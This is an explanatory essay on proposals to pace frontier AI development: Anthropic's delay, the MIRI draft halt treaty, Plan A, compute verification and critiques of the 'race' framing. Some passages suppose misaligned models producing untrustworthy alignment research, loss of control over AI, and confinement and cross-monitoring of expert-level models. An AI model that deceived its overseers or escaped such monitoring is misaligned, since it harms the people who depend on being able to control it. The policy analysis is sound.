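Anthropic has postponed the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. Amodei said no incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) and improve its alignment, and that it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Smaller research projects have continued.

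Anthropic has adopted a short version of the speed limit as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, its staff will not use the model for research on making future models more capable, although they may use it for safety and security. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. The company has moved dozens of technical staff from capability research to safety and security, with more than 100 others to follow, and says it has fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its own systems.

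Outsiders cannot check most of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The company had already told investors about the delay in the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its stock-market listing. The same critic concedes that the prospectus gives some reason to believe the company, because a false statement there carries legal risk. But the products that earn money this quarter came out on schedule, including two new models on 9 November.

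Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about a fifth of the American lead over China, if that lead is six and a half months. But it looks small compared with METR's estimate. A company that works twice as fast as last year but stops work for six weeks still makes nearly 1.8 times as much progress in a year, and Anthropic did not stop completely. Investors did not seem to mind. The shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day the essay came out, although index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons.

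### The race to the top

Amodei also has a theory, which he calls the "race to the top", of how one careful company can change the others. A company adopts a responsible practice and becomes known for it. This attracts good researchers, and rivals that lose them start to copy the practice. Amodei says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them to join his, and that after a few such conversations the other companies almost always take an interest. Customers and journalists can exert the same pressure. Published safety methods spread without this pressure, because anyone can use them.

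Amodei admits to "a real tension" in the race to the top. A company at the front has the most influence over the others, but its presence there also speeds up the whole field. He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy and says the company has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for safety. In a footnote he adds that the strategy works to some extent for a company in second place. Mowshowitz argues in response that if a follower can also raise standards, Anthropic has less reason to push the frontier, and that its rivals end up copying its speed along with its precautions. Amodei's evidence for the race to the top is mostly his own experience of hiring, and nobody can observe how the industry would have behaved without Anthropic.

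In response to his September essay, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", said that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks, and promised to admit evaluators with the same access. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". Neither man endorsed the whole plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Parekh lists Satya Nadella of Microsoft as another supporter and Jensen Huang of Nvidia as the dissenter. The White House Accord that six companies signed later that month recommended similar evaluators.

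The use of evaluators did spread, reaching OpenAI within hours, but there is much less sign that slowing down has spread. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and the day before Amodei's second essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's progress. A company that brings in evaluators gives up some privacy and convenience, whereas one that slows its schedule loses customers and perhaps its place among the leading companies. Rivals have copied the practice that requires less sacrifice, as one would expect in a prisoner's dilemma.

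### May competitors agree to slow down?

American competition law bans some agreements between rivals, such as fixing prices or limiting output, whatever the motive. Courts judge other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A promise between Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back their best products could look a lot like a limit on output. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the risk of an investigation may deter companies even from cooperation that would plainly do good. An article on the legal site Lawfare describes a coordinated pause as the sharpest form of the problem, because it may be both the most valuable thing companies could do for safety and the most exposed to legal challenge.

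The usual reply is that governments can change the rules. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could announce that they will apply the rule of reason to honest cooperation on safety, and Congress could give such cooperation legal protection, as another Lawfare article proposes. This would help companies share test results, but it might not cover an agreement to delay products. Amodei conceded in September that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. His proposed law would largely avoid the problem, because companies all required to wait 60 days would not need to agree on anything. Anything they try to arrange before Congress acts would still carry legal risk.

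### Would the leaders profit?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, accuses Amodei of inviting it. He argues that the leading companies would write the rules and shut everyone else out, because only companies with many lawyers could comply. He also thinks Amodei has written at length about aligning AI but has not addressed how to align the officials who would have the power to switch it off.

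Others question Anthropic's motive for calling in June for an option to slow down. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, summed up the company's position as wanting the government "to save us from... you". The AI researcher Gary Marcus called it "cost-free" rhetoric ahead of a stock-market listing, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* considers Anthropic's leaders sincere because they have worried about uncontrolled AI for years, though it accepts that any market leader would like its competitors to stop catching up.

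Whatever the motive, the principles would affect competition in different ways. Mandatory tests and audits cost roughly the same for a large company as for a small one, so they favour the large. Amodei would exempt everyone far from the frontier, which protects most start-ups, but a young company would then face the full cost just as it became a serious competitor. The waiting period, by contrast, restrains whoever has just built the most capable model and gives the companies behind it time to catch up. A leader that wanted only to protect its position would be unlikely to ask for that. Le Pogam's worry about the regulator is harder to answer, because an agency that can lengthen the wait and block training would have great power over a few very rich companies, which would have strong reasons to influence it.

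### How Beijing sees it

Chinese officials and state media treated the September essay as a plan for containment. Beijing called it a "Cold War playbook", Alberto reports, and the state newspaper Global Times described an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The charge has some basis, because Amodei asks for a slowdown and for tighter chip controls in the same essays, and he says openly that the United States must not lose its lead by slowing down. To Beijing, this looks like an offer to slow down only once China has stopped catching up.

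He defends the export controls by arguing that no American government would dare to slow down without them. He also supports the incident hotline that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September. Mowshowitz goes further and thinks the American lead is large enough to allow considerable caution, partly because he doubts that China would push the frontier far by itself. ChinaTalk's estimate of how much Chinese developers gain by following American work supports his view. Pacing among American companies may therefore not need China's consent at first, but it does need Washington's, and President Trump rejected the idea within days of the essay. The global step needs the consent of both governments, and the export controls that make pacing acceptable to some Americans make it harder for China to agree.

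### Is it enough?

Some of Amodei's sharpest critics share his fears but think he has asked for far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car near the edge of the Grand Canyon in thick fog. He wants to stop the car, whereas Amodei would only ease off the accelerator slightly. Häggström supposes that there will be six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, between full recursive self-improvement and the point where the company can no longer stop its AI. Waiting 14 days for each generation would then delay that point by 84 days, and he suspects that the real number of generations is smaller.

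On the same assumptions, the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants in law would gain 12 to 18 months, roughly the lower half of the "year or two" that he hoped for in September. The proposed law would come much closer to achieving its purpose than Anthropic's voluntary rule. Häggström objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait until its competitors must do the same. He believes that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. Writers on AI risk have been debating whether a company should stop alone, a proposal known as SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Scott Alexander has argued against it, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin have replied to him. Opponents argue that rivals would take the company's customers, investors and researchers, and would then set the pace without it. The case for stopping alone is strongest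 if the shock of a leading company shutting down its frontier work would move governments to act, but nobody has tested this.

Mowshowitz's own doubts are more about enforcement. He supports Amodei's positions on state laws and liability, and he wants independent audits of risk reports. But the large companies already test their models before release, so requiring tests changes little unless a bad result has consequences. A company could also write a risk report that satisfies the law and reveals nothing. He notes that Anthropic already keeps one safety framework to comply with a California law and another that it treats as the real one.

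Mowshowitz also presses Amodei to say whether he would want a pause if every country joined it. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" and gives three reasons: authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and developers can build it safely. A pause that China verifiably joined would remove the first reason. The benefits would still arrive, but later, so the main disagreement is over safety. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe development was impossible. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei does not explain in the essay why he thinks it is possible, or how the company would find out in time that it was wrong.

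## The case for a verified international slowdown or halt

Supporters of an international agreement would answer yes to Mowshowitz's question about a pause that every country joined, provided that each country could check on the others. Many share Amodei's fears but do not expect companies to hold back voluntarily for long, and a federal law would not bind anyone abroad.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China agreed to pause but nobody enforced the pact elsewhere, developers in other countries would probably catch up in a couple of years. The six-month estimate may be too low because, in ChinaTalk's view, Chinese developers would advance more slowly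 without American work to follow, but a longer delay would still end once someone else caught up.

To address Aschenbrenner's worry about "breakout", supporters of verification want an agreement that a government could safely sign even if it expected the other side to cheat, because inspectors would notice the cheating while there was still time to respond. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay on one such plan, describes it as an arms-control deal that would let each country take the time it needs without worrying that the other was cutting corners.

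### A halt: the draft agreement of November 2025

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has long warned about misaligned superintelligence. They start from a claim in a 2025 book by two of the institute's leaders that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. Their case does not depend on extinction being that certain. They say many experts put the chance at around 10 per cent, and that governments already take strict precautions against far smaller risks in the nuclear industry.

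The draft is a full treaty text with commentary. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could act only by consensus. A technical body would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits, and either country could veto its decisions. Other states would join to gain security and access to permitted AI, or to avoid sanctions. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without being a party, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

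The main limit is on training compute, which anyone can measure by counting operations. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They call their figures best guesses.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed only with approved methods and written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
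| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The ban starts well below the frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 20 times the limit. Further training has a lower limit because 50 to 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these, so governments could not stop people from using them, but they could limit how much people improve them.

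Anyone with more than 16 H100s, or chips of equal power, would have to keep them in a declared data centre. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. The limit the Commerce Department set in November for overseas data centres is about 47 times higher. Governments would have 120 days to find these chips, gather them into declared sites and submit a register of them, which they would update every 90 days. They would also ban research that advances general AI or helps people evade inspections.

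People could keep using existing models. The technical body could also exempt safety tests, self-driving cars, medical technology and other narrow uses, even above the main limit. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments start with confidence-building measures and add restrictions as political support grows. They set no end date for the halt. Governments might lift it once alignment researchers had a record of success over several years, experts agreed on methods that would work for superintelligence, and the world had a jointly monitored project to build it, which could take decades.

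The draft may already be out of date in one respect, because it mostly restricts training. Scher and colleagues warned that once a model can do much of the work of AI research, governments would also have to control how people run models, which requires more intrusive inspections. METR's finding that AI has helped to double the pace of Anthropic's work suggests that developers are close to this point or may have passed it.

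### A slowdown: Plan A

*AI 2040*, better known as Plan A, is a year-by-year story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

According to Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the forecasters think China might agree because its leaders would have the same worries about disruption and disaster as American ones, and because China is behind, so an enforced tie would suit it better than the present race. Washington would have more to give up because America is ahead. Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, says that in the story America makes only good choices while every other country follows its own interests.

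The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres that each could inspect. Other countries would join later and have little formal power. In return for joining, they would get data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth.

AI would keep improving under this agreement. Companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek would keep training and selling models below a capability ceiling that both governments raised at the same rate. They would have to publish their training code and algorithms but could keep their models' weights secret. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, quotes further limits from the plan, under which countries would confine AI-run industry to monitored zones and limit growth in their production of robots and computing power to fourfold a year.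 In 2032 the American cap would be 80 million robots and the equivalent of 5 billion H100 chips.

In the early 2030s developers would train more capable models under the rising ceiling. Around 2035 the governments would stop at models that match the best human experts, keep them in guarded data centres and put vast numbers of them to work on alignment. Around 2040, if researchers were confident they had solved alignment, governments would give AI systems the final say over things like nuclear weapons, so that nobody could use them in a coup. People would still decide ordinary policy. Nobody would build superintelligence before this handover. The reviewer notes that the plan seems carefully worded to avoid saying that handing over control would be wise.

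Much of the disagreement between the two proposals is about whether AI can help solve alignment. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that the work may take hundreds or thousands of years at human speed, and that many capable AI systems could do it far sooner. An agreement would also let developers use safer but less efficient methods, a sacrifice called a "safety tax". For example, many models write out their reasoning in words that people can monitor. Governments could ban more efficient models whose reasoning nobody can read, and developers could make up for the lost efficiency with extra compute.

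Scher and colleagues doubt that developers can rely on AI to solve alignment. A model too weak to be dangerous may also be too weak to solve the problem, and a stronger one may be misaligned and produce research that nobody can trust. Plan A would confine the models and have AI systems from other companies and countries monitor them. Alexander concedes that these measures would not contain a superintelligence, so the plan stops at expert level for several years. Which choice is safer therefore depends on how dangerous expert-level models turn out to be, which is unknown because nobody has had one to test.

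### How long an agreement would last

Washington and Beijing have so far agreed to hold talks and set up an incident hotline, but neither limits what anyone may build. Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox report that Plan A puts the chance of its proposal, or something like it, happening at 5 to 20 per cent. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent.

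*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* reports an estimate by one of the plan's authors that an international slowdown has about a 50 per cent chance of breaking down or seriously weakening in its first ten years. If that risk were constant, it would be about 7 per cent a year, and an agreement would have a one-in-eight chance of lasting 30 years. This is a strong argument against a halt that may need decades, and the main reason Plan A tries to finish in little more than a decade.

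The record of arms control is mixed. Alexander points out that the START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Scher and colleagues base much of their proposed agreement's structure on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. Scher and colleagues think a single such failure with superintelligence could be fatal.

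If Plan A broke down, the race could restart faster than before, because countries would have built up so much compute in the meantime. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* adds that a defector could immediately use all the algorithms that regulators had judged too dangerous, and that a single secret project might reach superintelligence within a week. Plan A's remedy is to make the compute easy to destroy. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its own in Canada. Neither could defend its data centres there, so each would destroy its own before the other could seize them, and both would fall back on smaller stores of chips agreed in advance.

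*Plan A by AI 2040* is unsure how stable this would be, but says that better knowledge of alignment might offset the danger of a faster restart. The November draft has a milder form of the same problem. Because it leaves existing chips in place, a country that broke the agreement could quickly begin a large training run. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories, rebuilding them might take a decade or more.

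### How inspectors would check

Both proposals rely on inspectors being able to find and monitor chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that compute is a promising target for verification because frontier AI requires it and outsiders can detect it, measure it and deny access to it. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, considers verification workable for some kinds of agreement but expects severe political resistance to detailed rules for mobile devices such as AI weapons. A government can admit inspectors to a commercial data centre much more easily than to its drones.

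Inspectors would start by finding existing chips. They would trace sales records, require owners to report their chips, and look for large data centres in satellite images and electricity use. Whistleblowers and surprise inspections could reveal more. These methods all exist, and Alexander reports the forecasters' estimate that they could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Smuggling can make sales records unreliable. American prosecutors allege that three people diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. That sum would buy about 80,000 H100s at the price Scher and colleagues give, $500,000 for 16.

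New chips are easier to track because only a few companies design them and a few factories make them. Auditors in each factory could count the output and follow every chip to a licensed buyer. Export licensing already does part of this, but joint American and Chinese inspection of chip factories would be new.

Inspectors would check the chips at the data centres against the register, by serial number where possible. Under the November draft, owners would have to announce any transfer 14 days ahead, and a broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction. Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors have long done similar work, so this step needs political consent more than new technology.

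Checking what the chips are doing is much harder. Inspectors have to distinguish training from inference, which is running a finished model to answer requests. During training, racks of chips send one another large updates to the model every few seconds, whereas inference can work with much less traffic. Inspectors could therefore hinder training but still allow inference by removing the fast connections between racks and limiting the speed of the rest. For a model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each, a full update is a trillion bytes. At 10 million bytes a second, it would take about 28 hours to leave the rack. However, engineers are developing ways to train with far less communication, and nobody knows how well these would work for frontier models.

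Another method is to record a data centre's traffic and rerun a random sample on a separate computer, to check whether an approved model gives the same answers. The sample can be small. If inspectors rerun one computation in every thousand, someone who slips in 5,000 illicit ones has about a 0.7 per cent chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰) of escaping notice. But a computer that inspectors trust may also expose trade secrets and users' private data to them. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this by using cryptography to prove that a computation is correct without revealing its contents, but in one recent small-scale test, producing the proof took over a million times as long as the original computation.

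Alexander thinks the monitoring equipment for data centres could be ready in one to two years. Chip makers might later build tamper-resistant monitors into the chips. Until then, Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuous physical access. Governments could therefore start counting chips now, but they would have to agree to very intrusive inspections or wait for better tools to know what a rival's chips were doing.

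### What a compute threshold can stop

The November draft leaves groups of up to 16 chips unmonitored because they are too slow to be much use for a banned training run. An H100 can in theory do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Suppose it manages 4 × 10¹⁴ in practice. For one chip to do 10²⁴ FLOP would then take

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds,

or about 79 years. A thousand chips would need 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds, about 29 days, and 16 chips would need about five years. Simpler 8-bit arithmetic is faster. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s could do 10²² FLOP in around a week, which implies about two years for 10²⁴. On either figure, someone with 16 chips would wait years for a model well short of the frontier.

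A state that had hidden as many as 80,000 H100s, the number that could have been bought for the value of the smuggled servers, could do 10²⁴ FLOP in under nine hours. Because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total, Scher and colleagues want governments to search for existing chips and not just wait for monitored new ones to outnumber them.

Plan A argues that a hidden project would still be slow compared with the monitored data centres. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, cites a median estimate that a competent secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5 per cent of the world's compute. Alexander reports the forecasters' calculation that even a project with 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The co-author nevertheless estimates a chance of about 20 per cent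 that a secret project would overtake the agreement or come close enough to force a response.

Plan A also makes the inspectors' task harder by letting compute grow. If total compute grew fourfold a year, it would be 64 times as large after three years. A hidden stock that was 0.5 per cent of the original total would be about 0.008 per cent of the new one, and inspectors would need far more precise records to notice it.

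### Better algorithms and the spread of ideas

A compute threshold also weakens as algorithms improve. If researchers find a method that reaches the same capability with a tenth of the compute, a model that used to take 10²⁴ FLOP will take 10²³, so 1,000 chips can train it in about three days and 16 chips in six months. A developer who stays just within the legal limit can also train a model that would once have taken 10²⁵ FLOP, more than three times what DeepSeek-V3 used.

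Scher and colleagues cite a historical estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, governments would have to cut the 16-chip limit to about five chips after one year and two after two years to keep the same protection. In about two and a half years they would be monitoring single chips, and eventually home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

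This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research, which they admit is normally a bad idea. They think the restrictions are feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Governments could interview these researchers, protect whistleblowers and check permitted training runs for unfamiliar methods. But developing a new algorithm may take only a few people and a modest computer, so it is much easier to hide than a data centre.

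Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach and makes companies publish their algorithms. A company then has less reason to look for a better one, since its competitors could copy it at once, and outside experts can judge the risks for themselves. Regulators would also try to make most progress come from extra compute, which is easier to monitor. However, secret projects could use the published research too. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that full publication would let secret projects use 38 per cent of all progress and give the public 90 per cent of the information that matters for safety decisions. If companies kept their algorithms under the strictest secrecy, secret projects could use only 7 per cent of progress, but the public would get none of that information.

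In an online discussion of the plan, one critic called for penalties for spreading AI research. The AI Futures Project replied that this would make it harder for the public to assess the risks, though it was open to stricter rules if they gained political support. Another participant pointed out that if American and Chinese officials watched each other's laboratories in secret, both governments would learn of any extremely efficient algorithm, and each could run it without the other knowing. Neither publication nor secrecy would be enough if someone found a way to build superintelligence on a few chips, and both proposals assume that this will not happen soon.

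### Power in the enforcing body

An organisation that can inspect every large data centre and forbid training runs would be very powerful. In the November draft, the American and Chinese vetoes protect those two governments from each other, but they give much less protection to other countries or to American and Chinese citizens. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* argues that democracies other than the United States would probably have little say under Plan A, because China would not risk losing a vote to them. It also accepts that the two governments might begin with Plan A and then turn it into something more authoritarian.

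Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and track researchers, but argue that the alternative is worse. Without a halt, they expect that a private company would probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, and that perhaps one to ten people would control it. They suggest narrow legal powers, openness and shared control between countries as safeguards. Their argument is convincing if superintelligence is close, but if it is far off or impossible, people would live under this monitoring for years and gain little.

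Some critics fear surveillance of ordinary computer users. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that a secret project would need to enlist about 5 to 10 per cent of the world's computers, which no government could do unnoticed. If consumer hardware production were on course to double, Plan A would consider limiting it or redesigning the chips so that nobody could train AI on them. This argument also depends on slow progress in algorithms, because a tenfold gain in efficiency would reduce the share of computers needed to between 0.5 and 1 per cent.

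### The cost of waiting

Scher and colleagues concede that a halt would mean giving up useful AI and would hurt industry and financial markets. Supporters of Plan A think the economy could still grow quickly during a slowdown. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, the plan forecasts that American output would grow by just over 80 per cent a year from 2033 even under the restrictions, while the reviewer expects 30 to 60 per cent. Both forecasts are far outside historical experience and assume that AI will soon do most human work. Rodriguez and Cox make the more modest claim that even if AI stayed at its present level, its effects over 20 years would be as large as those of the internet.

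A delay also prolongs dangers that better AI might reduce. Alexander mentions nuclear war and engineered pandemics. He thinks waiting too long could become riskier than going ahead, and he would accept a delay of decades but not centuries.

Whether the delay is worth it depends mostly on how much it lowers the risk. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, about 60 million people would die during a ten-year delay whom AI could have saved. With some 8 billion people alive, the delay would save as many lives on average if it lowered the chance of human extinction by 0.75 percentage points. If AI could prevent every death, the delay would have to lower the chance by 7.5 points. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent might accept the delay even then, if they thought ten years of work would remove most of the danger, but someone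 who puts it at 0.1 per cent would reject the delay in both cases.

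## The case that the race is misdescribed

Some critics reject the description of AI development as a race. People who want the United States to stay ahead, to control how fast its companies move or to sign a treaty with China usually assume that description is right. The critics accept that companies and governments are hurrying, but they doubt that the fastest will win what people expect. They have several reasons, and a reader can accept one without the others.

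### No finish line

The White House's AI plan compares the contest with China to the space race. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) reply that the space race had a clear end point, the Moon landing, while AI has none. A military lead in AI lasts only until the rival develops or copies the same capability. To make the lead permanent, the leader would have to conquer the rival, destroy its ability to do AI research or threaten it with annihilation. Arbel and Tokson think officials should tell the public if this is what they mean by "winning".

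They also argue that a fast leader speeds up its followers, because knowledge leaks. Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The company kept its methods secret, but the release showed that the approach worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, also a reasoning model. Other followers copy more directly through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Anthropic has described campaigns by three Chinese companies that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges.

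Spies could steal the models themselves. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a scale of five security levels, on which only the fifth would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. AI companies are generally at level two or three, and a few months of quick fixes would be very unlikely to get them to level four.

The commercial argument is that network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it, do little to keep customers loyal to a language model, although they do keep people on a social network their friends have joined. On Cursor, a programming tool that offers models from several companies, the most used model changed nearly every month in 2025, according to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. In April 2026, four of the six most used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies'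 models, were Chinese.

Arbel and Tokson concede that some technological leads have lasted for decades. Their examples are stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, where the leaders rely on enormous investment and on manufacturing skills that nobody has fully written down. Manufacturers use extreme ultraviolet machines to make the most advanced AI chips, so the argument from leaks is much stronger against a lasting lead in models than against a lasting lead in chips. Supporters of export controls could accept most of that argument, since they want to close the leaks and keep the advantage in chips.

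### A prize that may harm the winner

Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, raises a different objection in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026). She accepts that many people are building AI as fast as they can, but she distinguishes what they are doing from what would be good for them. She imagines chess champions who play fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for checkers because they have misunderstood how to win.

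Her main image is of rival cities, each hurrying to drag a wooden horse through its gates before its enemies get one. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers, so a city shouldn't want the biggest horse in its square just because other cities are dragging them in. Grace thinks the distinction matters because people use the race to justify imposing heavy burdens on others and to dismiss attempts at coordination. Both arguments hold only if speed is in the racers' interest, and the fact that they are racing doesn't prove that it is.

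Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reasons for racing are also reasons to fear the race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals might go to war to stop a country from building it. Its developers might also lose control of it, and whoever kept control might have enough power to undermine democracy at home. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that the country that starts the race may lose it.

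Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain why racing to build advanced AI could make that AI more dangerous. If racing doubles the pace of development, each generation of models lasts half as long before a better one replaces it, so researchers have half as much time to study it or use it for safety work. They therefore reach each new level of capability having done less safety research.

The strength of this objection depends on how much a country values each possible outcome. Suppose, for illustration, that it values winning with AI it can control at 100, and a disaster in which nobody keeps control at 0. If it is careful, it has a 50 per cent chance of coming first and a 10 per cent risk of disaster. If it races, those figures rise to 80 and 30 per cent. If the country also values a rival's victory at 0, being careful scores 45 on average and racing scores 56. If it values a rival's victory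 at 50, being careful scores 67.5 and racing scores 63. Two people who agree about the danger of AI can therefore still disagree about racing, because one fears a Chinese victory much more than the other does.

### How talk of a race can start one

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh were early to treat the language of a race as a danger in its own right. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), they warned that both talk of a race and a real race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) similarly warns that the race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes precautions and cooperation less likely.

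Arbel and Tokson call the idea of a race a "hyperstition", a belief that becomes true because people act on it. This could happen through the security dilemma, because a rival's response to heavy investment would seem to confirm that there was a race. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) traces the comparison with the Cold War largely to officials and commentators who treat AI as a matter of national security.

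Companies have also used the story of a race with China to seek government money and looser rules. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) recounts a *New Yorker* report that in 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks. He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that Altman's claim was a sales pitch. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".

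Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the idea of a race to a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the stronger forms of the race story as almost exclusively Western. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, a 2025 article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke found no sign of a huge Chinese state project to build AGI. They argue that American companies are racing one another to build it. Most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close, and the government cared more about using AI to raise productivity.

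Transformer's article adds some checkable facts, but it isn't independent confirmation, because one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors wrote it and it comes from the same body of research. China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. In its five-year plan, released in March 2026, China promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing has not gathered the country's compute into one place, as a national project to build AGI would probably require. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still thought China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

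Other evidence fits this view less well. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that in April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI was a "strategic technology" and urged officials to master advanced chips. It also cautions that scholars have to infer Beijing's aims from public statements because its internal discussions are opaque. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. China may also be holding back partly out of necessity. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on compute made little sense for companies with few advanced chips and less money. If so, supporters of export controls could credit the controls with some of China's apparent restraint.

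The effect of race talk on China's actions is harder to show. Transformer reports that at a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the opening line of the White House plan, about a race for "global dominance", made it very hard for Chinese advocates of safety rules to make their case. But this is only one anecdote, and the export controls, which have hurt Chinese companies far more than any speech, are more likely to have caused Beijing's push for its own chips. Still, fear of losing a race to AGI was reportedly among the reasons for those controls, so the idea of a race may have influenced China through American policy.

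### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that any single breakthrough will transform the world quickly enough to decide a race. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades to do it. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products that use it, and the slow adoption of those products by people and organisations, and they argue that each stage has its own limits on speed.

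Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because they first had to redesign their factories around it. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

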